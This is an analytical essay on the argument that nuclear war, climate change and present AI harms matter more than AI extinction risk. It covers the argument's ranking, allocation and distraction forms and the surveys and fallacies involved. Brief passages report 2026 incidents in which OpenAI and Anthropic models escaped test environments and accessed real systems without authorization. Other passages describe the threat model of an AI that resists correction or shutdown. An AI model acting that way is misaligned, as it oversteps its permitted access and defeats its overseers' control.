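# Arguments that other dangers matter more than AI risk: their forms, their soundness and their effect on attention

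## What does it mean to say that another danger matters more than AI?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe that it could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. A common reply is that other dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or the harm AI systems already do, deserve the attention instead. This reply, the other-dangers argument, holds in its general form that AI risk deserves less concern or fewer resources because some other danger is greater, more certain or more urgent. Philosophers, computer scientists, columnists and the editors of a leading scientific journal have all made the argument, but they have not all meant the same thing by it.

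On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on research there and at its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development in response. Evan Hubinger, whom Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, identified as Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI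 systems pursue the aims that people intend.) Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 percent.

Columnists responded within a week. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, described Hubinger's number as "plucked out of thin air" and listed fraud and deepfakes among the dangers that urgently need laws. On the same day, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Neither argument requires Coxon to be lying. Ball thought he was sincere, and Lennard intended the point to hold whatever people in the industry believe. The older charge that such warnings are marketing was also a poor fit for Coxon, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months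 before his equity would have vested.

Coxon compared AI with other dangers before the critics did. He wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," a line quoted in a second essay by Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. That claim ranks AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, and it needs evidence just as much as the opposite ranking does.

### Existential risk and present harms

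The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in 2002: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction and outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes such an outcome. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to it. People might cause a catastrophe with AI's help, through malice or accident, for example by designing a new pathogen. Or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist attempts to correct it or shut it down.

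Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud, job loss and surveillance. Crawford and Calo (2016) cited an investigation which found that the algorithms American judges use to predict reoffending mistakenly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. A decade later, the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* listed deepfake scams and sexual images made without consent, mostly of women and girls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between risks with documented harms and risks that are more uncertain but could be severe.

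Both camps use terms for danger loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the extinction debate, moves between lethal weapons and structural violence without noting the change, while Yoshua Bengio, a leading voice on the other side, uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. They limit their own definition to extinction. This choice affects any comparison, because a danger that could ruin hundreds of millions of lives without threatening the species ranks low when measured by extinction but very high when measured by suffering.

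Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, gives an example of extinction being confused with lesser catastrophes. Prideaux traced a circulating claim of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade to a misreported survey of 272 AI experts. The survey had asked about "catastrophic outcomes", which it defined to include anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hubinger's post seems a more likely source, and Hubinger did mean extinction. Still, Prideaux is right that the two thresholds are far apart, since extinction would mean about eight thousand times as many deaths as the survey's threshold of a million.

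Some events belong to both categories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, treated the same incident as an ordinary security failure at a company that had switched off safeguards and left open a route to the internet.

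### Three claims in one reply

"Other dangers matter more" can contain three separate claims. The ranking claim is that another danger is bigger, more likely or nearer than AI risk. The allocation claim is that the next unit of money, time or political effort should go to that other danger. The distraction claim is that talking about AI catastrophe makes people or governments neglect something else.

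Any of the three can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a county is in danger from house fires and an aging dam, and some residents say fires matter more.

Fires may well kill more people than the dam over the next fifty years, and if so, the claim that ranks fires above the dam is true. But if the fire service is fully staffed and nobody inspects the dam, the next thousand dollars does more good spent on the dam. And if residents who worry about the dam still test their smoke alarms, that worry hasn't distracted them from fires.

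In another version of the example, the dam is the greater danger, but engineers cannot start repairs until they get survey results next year, while smoke alarms are cheap and work today. The next thousand dollars should then go to alarms, even though fires are the smaller danger.

Or suppose that the dam is the greater danger and repairs could begin tomorrow, but the council has spent so many evenings discussing it that it forgot to renew the fire code. Talk of the dam has then caused the council to neglect fire safety, even though the next thousand dollars should still go to repairing the dam.

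Each claim also needs different evidence. The county needs probabilities and death tolls to rank the two dangers. Allocating money requires prices, current budgets and some idea of which measures work. To test whether talk of the dam distracts from fires, the county would have to compare what its council did about fires before and after that talk began, or look at a similar county with no dam.

Assessing the ranking claim for AI requires forecasts and the historical record of other catastrophes, and assessing the allocation claim requires figures on what governments and funders already spend and what more spending would buy. Researchers can test the distraction claim by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others no headlines, then compared how the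 groups rated AI's immediate risks. Such an experiment measures individuals' opinions just after reading, so it cannot show whether a legislature with a full calendar drops one bill to make room for another.

Swoboda and colleagues set out what a critic would have to prove about institutions. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four supposed effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. The paper is not a neutral source, because co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. The questions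 are still fair, and the critic's argument requires the answer to all of them to be yes.

Published versions of the argument contain different claims. A book review in The Spectator Australia (2025) comes close to purely ranking the dangers, with solar storms, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter, biowarfare and asteroids all "far more likely to destroy the planet" than AI. Lennard's column relies on the claim about distraction. Its key word, "convenient", falls a little short of the full claim, because a distraction can suit a company without distracting anyone.

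*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) makes all three claims within a page. It ranks other AI risks as equal to extinction in importance and "much more urgent". Its allocation claim is that those risks "should be our priority". Its distraction claim is that a focus on rogue AI "might exacerbate the more likely risks", because the industry leaders who sound the alarm also propose regulations that would cement their own power. Distraction claims usually warn of neglect, but this one warns of active harm. Refuting the ranking would leave the other two claims unanswered.

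### "It cannot happen" and "it is too early"

People who argue that other dangers matter more than AI often also object that superintelligence is impossible or too far off. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to AI risk into six families. It places "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections, and lists "Something Else is More Important" and "Too Far" separately among the objections about priorities. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who distinguishes denial of the problem from "deflection", in which people accept that the problem is real but say that there are more important things to work on. Russell's word prejudges the matter by implying that these people are dodging the problem, when they may be right about priorities.

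A critic who believes an AI catastrophe is impossible does not need to compare it with other dangers, because any real danger, however minor, matters more than an impossible one. The dispute is then about what AI systems can do, and facts about nuclear war, climate change or biased algorithms are irrelevant to it.

"Too early to worry" is an objection about timing. Someone can hold that AI is the greatest danger humanity will ever face and still think that work on it today is a waste, because nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like. A popular analogy compares the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) includes the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. Yampolskiy's earlier paper adds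 that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence. The dispute therefore depends on whether the protective work will take longer than the time that remains. Timing can also enter a ranking claim, when someone says that another danger is nearer, but "too early" works as an objection even if AI is the only danger.

Writers seldom keep these apart. Two days after Coxon's post, the AI critic Gary Marcus published a reply that contains all of them, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, complains that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill every human, and argues that a constant focus on extinction has made AI's real harms worse. A convincing extinction scenario would answer the complaint about explanation, but it wouldn't rebut the charge that the warnings have made OpenAI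 and Anthropic richer and more powerful.

### From 2016 to 2026

The distraction claim is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to an article that Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published in *Nature* in October 2016, the week the White House released a report on the future of AI. Crawford and Calo had helped to organize the workshops behind that report. They wrote that thought experiments about a machine takeover and puzzles about whom a driverless car should run over had come to dominate public debate. Meanwhile, hospitals, courts and employers were using AI systems without an agreed method of measuring their lasting effects on people. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Their complaint and proposed remedy were mostly about research. They wanted funders to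 put much more into studying the social effects of deployed systems.

By 2023 the dispute was about what governments should do. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On May 15, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that AI's risks are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

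Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that most later versions of the argument address: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The word "alongside" in the statement puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking it above them or settling how to divide money among the three. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, describing a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", though the release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. The signatories had therefore not asked anyone to neglect other dangers, but they had invited a comparison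 with them. Lazar and colleagues made that comparison the same day. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change, which the statement left out, had very likely already begun its catastrophic phase. They asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing.

In a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* argued mainly that doomsday talk helps technology companies and hinders regulation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that people can worry about two things at once and that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the risk of an AI doomsday. Connelly was then director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price had been its academic director.

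The argument was back in the news before Coxon resigned. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarming statements fit a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The September warnings then gave critics more to respond to, because within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk were themselves calling for a slowdown. Most of the replies contrasted AI's future dangers with its present ones. In October, Prideaux instead put climate change first, while granting that the risk of extinction from AI exists and "rolls my gut".

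## Which other dangers are named, and who names them?

### Nuclear war and climate change

In a 2018 essay for The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker put nuclear war and climate change ahead of AI, arguing that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He considered those two dangers unmistakable and expected them to seem less urgent if people saw them listed beside exotic scenarios whose probability is tiny or unknown.

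Pinker's explanation was that people judge small probabilities badly, so they imagine each scenario and treat whatever they can picture as likely. Someone who can picture a robot takeover as easily as a nuclear exchange will then fear both about equally. Pinker also worried about fatalism, citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, they had to focus on looking after themselves and the people they love.

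But every doomsday warning encourages fatalism, including warnings about nuclear war and the climate. People's limited capacity for worry is a reason to choose among dangers, but to leave out AI, Pinker also needed the claim that it matters less than the others. He supported that claim by comparing AI with the Y2K bug, a fault in the way old software stored dates. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs before January 1, 2000, and many countries that had made no preparations had no problems either. He thought the fear of AI rested on similar mistakes. He argued that humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved that way, whereas engineers can design an intelligence without the desire. He also argued that an AI could wreck the world by misunderstanding its instructions only if people brilliant enough to build it were foolish enough to give it control without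 testing it.

The point about testing has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model got into real computer systems during a test. Nothing close to a catastrophe followed, but capable engineers had lost track of a system while they were checking it. Pinker makes all three claims: AI is a lesser danger than nuclear war and climate change, effort should go to those two, and talk of AI doom makes people take the other two less seriously. If he is wrong about the ranking, the same finite budget is a reason to spend more on AI risk.

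Prideaux, writing on October 24, 2026, put climate change first because its damage is already documented. She cited an estimate of 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of the ways that warming kills, along with economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. She also complained that climate scientists have spent decades meeting ever higher demands for proof, while readers accepted an alarming number about AI almost at once.

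The complaint has some force. By Prideaux's figures, climate change has already caused enough financial loss to count as a catastrophe in the survey behind that number. The deaths she cites would take about ten years to reach the survey's other threshold of one million. Climate change is therefore much the more certain danger. But past losses can't show which danger has the worse possible outcome, because nobody will ever have a record of human extinction.

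Prideaux also makes the distraction claim, citing a scene from a monthly gathering of neighbors. Some people there were trying to reach friends in Nepal after devastating floods, while others huddled around a phone showing a meme about AI wiping out humanity. The scene suggests that AI doom is the more gripping topic, but it doesn't show whether anyone there did less for Nepal as a result.

### Pandemics, migration and poverty

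In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the longest list of rival dangers in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema that responded to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They named climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises as more pressing dangers outside AI. They added surveillance, disinformation, job losses and biased decisions as dangers from AI itself. Three of the four, all AI researchers, worked at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google.

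They rank extinction by a rogue superintelligence low, considering it possible but extremely unlikely. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would cut off its own supplies unless machines already ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Each step toward such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger growing and step in.

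Richards and colleagues then rejected an argument resembling Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, and no further debate is possible. They answered that people do not set priorities this way. Asteroids have struck the Earth before, yet governments spend little on deflecting them and far more on clean energy, because a large strike is improbable. They added that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited time. The essay therefore also makes the allocation and distraction claims.

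Richards and colleagues wrote that a focus on extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". The second claim needs more support than they give it. If attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry holds only if the checkpoints work, so that people dealing with today's problems would notice the larger one in time. Someone who expects AI to improve faster than institutions can react has no reason to assume the checkpoints will work.

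They also guessed that most AI researchers would oppose government control of advanced AI on the model of nuclear weapons research, and took this as a sign that the researchers did not really believe in the extinction risk. That guess looks weaker now that Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, has reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Researchers could want a slowdown without wanting nuclear-style control, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession thinks the danger is remote.

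The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. Richards and colleagues wanted some research on existential risk to continue, and objected only to making it a global priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Lennard later remarked that this level is not very high, calling international commitments to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars "pitiful".

Poverty gets less attention in these essays. Pinker mentions extreme poverty as something countries are escaping. Richards and colleagues say that preventing "massive, unnecessary suffering" should come first, but they mean suffering from technologies that exist or soon will. They discuss economic hardship mainly as something AI could worsen through lost jobs and concentrated wealth.

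### The harms AI already does

In September 2026 the other dangers named by the most prominent critics also came from AI. Besides fraud and deepfakes, Ball named sexual images of children and breaches of copyright as dangers that call for new laws. He credited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, with the point that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real ones, intentionally or not.

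Ball's most specific complaint was that some descriptions of AI blame the software and draw attention away from the company's engineers. News reports said the OpenAI model that broke out of its test had "gone rogue", and a report that OpenAI commissioned on the incident described the AI agents as having "workstreams" and "R&D projects". This version of the distraction claim has a clear mechanism, and researchers could test it by checking whether readers of "rogue AI" stories hold companies less responsible than other readers do. The claim could be true even if the extinction risk is high, and people who fear superintelligence have at least as much reason as Ball to want careless companies held to account.

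In his October essay for the magazine Prospect, Ball blamed the press and politicians as well as the industry. He argued that technology companies have been able to set the terms of debate because they can draw on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, while journalists have few tools for questioning technical experts. His example was a September 9 interview on the BBC's Newsnight. When Geoffrey Hinton said that a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express astonishment, though she might have asked how anyone arrives at such a number.

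Lennard put data centers and the military use of AI first. She found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, because they came as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well, since the executives spoke within days of it. Opposition to data centers may also have kept growing whatever the executives said.

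### AI ahead of climate change

People who worry about AI also rank dangers against each other. On May 5, 2023, days after he announced his departure from Google, Hinton said in an interview that AI could pose a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023), he says he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change" and calls it "a huge risk, too". He ranked the two threats by urgency but did not say that anyone should do less about the climate.

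The headline of Daniel (2023), *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, changed Hinton's "more urgent" to "bigger", which is a different claim. It also quoted his reason: "It's not at all clear what you should do." Not knowing the remedies is a good reason to start research early, but it also makes it harder to know what more funding would achieve, so it doesn't by itself show that the money should go to AI.

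The British mathematician Timothy Gowers has moved somewhat toward Hinton's view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote on October 16 that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice". He admitted that he had thought much less about AI and had partly avoided the subject for fear of the moral duties that might follow. He began reading seriously about it after he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

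Gowers described himself as far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk. His argument was closer to a claim about where to direct effort, and he did not offer a new ranking of dangers. He wrote that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The arithmetic is correct (a thousandth of about eight billion people), and the argument doesn't depend on AI being a greater danger than climate change. But nobody has shown that mathematicians could lower the probability by that much.

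He admits his own ignorance, which is useful for judging everyone else in this debate. People tend to worry about the danger they have studied. That is a reason to be equally wary when an environmental writer ranks climate change first and when an AI researcher such as Coxon says that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI.

### How common the argument is among the public

Columns and interviews show that people make the argument, but they are weak evidence of how many accept it. The research organization Rethink Priorities looked into this in 2023. It had already found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26 percent disagreed. For a follow-up study, it recruited another 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, showed them the statement, and asked them to explain in their own words why they agreed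 or disagreed.

The researchers analyzed only the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and another reviewed the sorting and coded the comments again. A comment could fall under several themes. The most common theme, in 36 percent of the comments, was that other priorities matter more. Many respondents named pandemics and nuclear war, the two other dangers in the statement itself. Climate change came up particularly often among the dangers that the statement leaves out. In 23 percent of the comments, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22 percent they said that AI was not a threat yet. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

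About 123 people, or 36 percent of those who disagreed with the statement, gave this argument. They made up roughly one in nine of everyone in the study, so the argument is the leading objection to the statement but a minority view among the public. Even that figure may overstate how many people want AI risk set aside. The statement invites a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and a person who disagrees because nuclear war is worse might still support strict rules for AI. The researchers raised this possibility. They also warned that people often make up reasons after reaching a view, so answering the stated objection might not change anyone's mind.

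Forty-three percent of respondents younger than the median age of 30 said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older respondents. Rethink Priorities suggested that the gap reflects young people's concern about climate change and other progressive causes. But the researchers found the gap by searching the data for differences, and they recommended checking it in a larger sample.

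### How common it is among experts on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people who talk about AI at length, using the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from science and technology. Language models extracted and summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into reasoning chains, each with a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including any the guest left unspoken. At every step, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their results with the source and produced a final version.

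The process produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story and found 38 such stories on the optimistic side. The supplementary tables of the September 2026 version show how many speakers told each story.

| Optimistic argument about existential risk | Speakers |
|---|---|
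| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 |
| Other catastrophic threats outweigh AI | 5 |
| Advanced AI will help to solve other existential threats | 5 |
| AI has no evolved drives, so it has no motive to attack | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful rules and crowds out real concerns | 4 |
| AI's real danger is that it amplifies social and economic harms | 4 |
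| Superintelligence is too distant to be urgent | 2 |
| Biological risk is worse than AI risk | 1 |

The five speakers who argued that other threats outweigh AI named climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and wars that AI makes possible. According to the models' summaries, they reasoned that these threats are more credible than an AI takeover, so concern, planning and resources should go to them first. Twice as many speakers argued that superintelligence is not coming soon. Guests who know the technology usually dismiss the risk by doubting that superintelligence will exist, whereas members of the public who rejected the statement most often cited other priorities.

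Five speakers also cited nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, but as reasons to build advanced AI, which they believed could solve problems that humans cannot. A rival danger therefore doesn't settle what to do about AI, even among optimists.

A broader definition of the other-dangers argument could also include the speakers who said that doom talk crowds out real concerns, those who put social and economic harms first, the two who thought superintelligence too distant to be urgent and other threats immediate, and the one who ranked biological risk higher. With the original five, these make 16 of the 101 optimistic chains in the tables, or about one in six. One speaker on the pessimistic side also complained that talk of an AI uprising hides the damage that everyday systems do.

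These numbers are small, and they come from guests one host chose. A guest who never mentioned climate change may not have been asked about it. Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the reasoning chains, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But they were checking the extraction of the chains, and the count of five also depends on how the models separated one story from another.

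For its main result, the study traced each disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist to its root, the disagreement that would remain after the others were resolved. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the roots were disagreements about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. In one comparison, Sam Altman and another guest disagreed about whether one concern crowds out attention to another. The study classed this as a causal disagreement, which means that evidence could in principle resolve it.

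### What AI researchers worry about most

A survey from University College London gives critics of AI doom further evidence. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6 percent. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

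In a survey of AI researchers, malicious use led the concerns at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk came to 3.4 percent. O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it. Karanam went further in her account of the same survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering in the headline, "Our survey suggests not".

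The survey cannot support that headline. It asked for a single greatest worry, so a researcher who feared misinformation most and extinction almost as much would count only under misinformation. The same reasoning would dismiss many present harms, since fraud, the first danger on Ball's list, was the chief worry of 0.9 percent, and bias of 4.5 percent. With answers split among fifty categories, nearly every category has a small share, and existential risk ranked sixteenth.

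The survey also splits related concerns into separate categories. Besides existential risk, it had codes for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together, the five cover at most 12 percent of answers, since one answer could carry several codes. For a fair comparison, the misuse categories must be combined too, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or careless use. The survey therefore does show that in mid-2024 researchers mentioned human conduct more often than runaway machines. The boundary between the two groups is blurred, however, because a researcher's fear of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could have been coded as malicious use.

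Experts did not reach a consensus even when they could name several concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey of 272 experts that Prideaux discussed, asked for their top three over the five years to 2030. Only 27 percent chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Neither survey asked anyone to compare AI with nuclear war or climate change, so neither can support the claim that those dangers are greater.

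Asking for a probability gives quite a different impression. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, respondents put the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity at about 5 percent, Gizmodo reported. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that an organization focused on existential risk had run the survey. But its result is compatible with theirs, because a person can think that extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

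Researchers' worries also vary with what they expect of the technology. About half of the London respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans across most tasks, is inevitable. Five percent of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it was not inevitable. Expectations may have changed a good deal since then. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The researchers in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026 had seen two more years of progress, and more than half of them wanted frontier development to slow down or stop. Some of them might still name fraud or job losses if asked for their greatest worry.

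## When is "there are worse problems" a fallacy?

A researcher whose greatest worry is fraud has not said that anyone should ignore the risk of extinction. It takes an argument to get from one view to the other. In its barest form, the argument has one premise and a conclusion:

1. Danger B is worse than danger A.
2. Therefore, danger A does not deserve attention.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "There are worse problems" is not a valid argument for ignoring a danger, because the lesser of two dangers can still deserve attention. An aging dam might threaten far more people in a county than house fires do, and residents would still be right to buy smoke alarms.

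The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that only the worst danger deserves attention, but hardly anyone could accept that premise. If the worst danger were nuclear war, everyone working on climate change, cancer or road safety would have to stop, and so would the critics who want new laws on deepfakes. A milder, more sensible premise is that each danger deserves attention in proportion to its size, but then the lesser danger still deserves some attention.

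*What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) gives the hypothetical case of someone who criticizes a country for how it treats LGBTQ people and hears in reply about state-sanctioned killings of leaders around the world. The paper argues that moral judgment is not always a matter of ranking bad things, and that nobody could rank them without first examining each one on its own. Likewise, a person can only know that nuclear war is the greater danger if somebody has studied AI risk closely enough to estimate it, so the ranking cannot be a reason for never studying AI risk.

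### Relative privation and the false dilemma

Dismissing a problem merely because a worse one exists is the fallacy of relative privation, sometimes called the "not as bad as" fallacy. *Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023) gives the example of a radio listener who heard that President Trump wanted to ban some flavors of vape pods and texted the station, "What about guns?"

Suppose a senator opposes a bill that would make AI companies report serious safety incidents, and the only reason the senator gives is that a nuclear war could kill billions. The senator may well be right about nuclear war, but the comparison is irrelevant to whether the reports would be useful or what they would cost. The senator also hasn't shown that passing the bill would delay any measure against nuclear war.

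A false dilemma presents two options as the only ones and as incompatible, when people could choose both or something else. Bowell finds one in the claim that governments had to choose between saving lives and saving the economy during the Covid-19 pandemic. She adds that many workers with little sick leave faced a real dilemma of this kind, since they risked their health by going to work and their income by staying home.

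The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell came close to a false dilemma in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She said that "putting all the focus" on existential threats takes it away from things that are important now. Taken literally, her remark allows only two options, all of the focus on existential threats or none of it. But a legislature can divide its attention. In 2024, California's passed bills on deepfakes and a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, though the governor vetoed the latter. A reporter with one afternoon to write one story has less room to cover both.

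However, Mitchell had a better argument. She had just called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative", and pointing out a false dilemma doesn't answer that objection.

### Whataboutism and the red herring

In everyday speech, "whataboutism" can mean almost any reply that starts with "what about". *Whataboutery* (O'Connell, 2020) describes a more specific pattern. One person says that something is wrong and we should act on it, and another replies that something else is equally wrong, so we should condemn and act on that too. The reply often implies that the first speaker is biased or a hypocrite. In a 1974 letter to The Irish Times, Sean O'Conaill complained about "the Whatabouts", who answered every condemnation of the Provisional IRA by naming something its enemies had done.

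Whataboutism differs from relative privation because it complains of unequal treatment, so the other problem need not be worse. In Bowell's example, a father tells his son Billy to tidy his room before football practice. Billy refuses because his brother's room is just as messy and their father let his brother go out. Billy may have a fair complaint about his father, but his room is still a mess.

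In *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, Barceló Aspeitia (2020) defends some replies of this kind, using a courtroom scene from the television drama *The Good Wife*. A wedding planner has refused to work for a gay couple, citing her religion. A lawyer gets her to admit that Jesus condemned divorce but never homosexuality, and that she has planned weddings for divorced people. Barceló Aspeitia argues that the lawyer's question is fair because it gives the court a reason to suspect that the planner is hiding her real motive. Such a question becomes a fallacy when the suspicion is unjustified.

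Suppose the head of an AI company warns about extinction, and a critic asks, "What about the deepfakes people make with your product?" By Barceló Aspeitia's standard, the question is legitimate if the company has done little about them, because the neglect gives people a reason to doubt the executive's motives. But the critic would be wrong to conclude that the risk of extinction must be small, because insincere people can give correct warnings. The company's neglect is also no reason to doubt a warning from someone who doesn't sell AI.

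Casey and Aikin describe another form of whataboutism that involves no charge of hypocrisy. In their example, Tamir wants to buy a dishwasher, and Ronda asks sensible questions about the price, the heat and the installation. She then asks about the noise, the water, the electricity bill, the residue on the glasses and how much they will miss drying the dishes together. The number of objections starts to make Tamir's proposal look bad, even if none of the later ones matters much.

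Naming eight rival dangers, as Richards and colleagues did in their essay for Noema, does no more than naming one to show that AI is a lesser danger. But they also argued separately that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely, and a reply to them has to address that argument.

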